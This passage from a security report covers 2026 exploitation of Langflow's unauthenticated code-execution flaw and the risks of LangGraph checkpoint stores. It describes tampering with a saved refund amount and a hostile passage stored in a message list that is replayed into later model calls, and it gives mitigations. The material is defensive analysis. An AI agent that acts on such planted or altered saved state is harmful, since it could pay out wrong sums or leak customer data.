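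By September, attackers had turned to an older flaw, CVE-2026-0768, which lets anyone run Python on a Langflow server without logging in (Arghire, 2026, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*). Researchers at Trend had reported it in July 2025, and its details became public in January 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks*. VulnCheck's decoy servers recorded over 360 attempts within days, according to SecurityWeek, as attackers searched for secret keys and environment variables. Either validating the submitted text before running it as code or requiring a login would have blocked this attack.

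The decoys measure attackers' activity but not the number of victims. The 360 attempts came from only about 20 addresses, according to Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys*. VulnCheck also counts more than 15,000 successful attempts through three other Langflow flaws, but these succeeded against decoys with no real customers, so the count for real servers could be higher or lower.

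Official records of exploitation can go out of date. In February, GCVE's *Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) listed exploitation of CVE-2026-0768 as "none", but attacks began six months later. The statements that nobody has exploited LangGraph's unsafe loading may also be out of date, since they describe what the maintainers knew when they wrote them.

CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026) warned in August of attacks through another Langflow flaw. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported exploitation attempts in October, and The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reported fixes for two more critical flaws in November. These reports can't be used to estimate how often LangGraph is attacked, because they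 cover Langflow, and developers build LangGraph into their own applications and expose it to the internet in many different ways.

### Risk that passes from one run to the next

The probability models describe how risk accumulates within a single run, but a checkpoint database stores data from many runs. A refund with no redrafting leaves four checkpoints that contain the customer's details. After a thousand such refunds, the shop holds about 4,000 copies, and one faulty search could expose all of them. The risk of a leak therefore depends on how long the shop keeps its checkpoints as well as on what happens in any single run.

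Saved state can also change what a later run does. Check Point warns that an attacker who controls a LangGraph server can read past conversations and manipulate the agent from then on. Write access to the database may be enough to do some of this, even if the loader is safe. Suppose a £60 refund is waiting overnight for approval and someone changes the saved amount to £120. When the run resumes, LangGraph starts at the paused node and does not repeat the earlier retrieval, query or review. Strict loading would not catch the change, because the new amount is still an ordinary number.

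Prompt instructions give no protection here, because the program loads the checkpoint before any model processes them. Passage filters do not help either, because saved state does not come through the retriever. If last month's run saved a hostile passage in an appending message list, the next model call on that thread will include the passage, even if the shop installed a filter this week.

Developers have to protect both the saved data and the point where the workflow uses it. The LangGraph maintainers advise developers to restrict who can write to the checkpoint database and to replace credentials after a suspected intrusion. The shop can also delete checkpoints once a claim is closed, and check the refund against the original order again just before paying. Upgrading the software blocks the attack, but altered checkpoints remain and stolen keys still work. Holm Security therefore tells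 anyone who ran an exposed Langflow server to assume that attackers got in, and to replace its administrator, cloud, AI-service and SSH keys.
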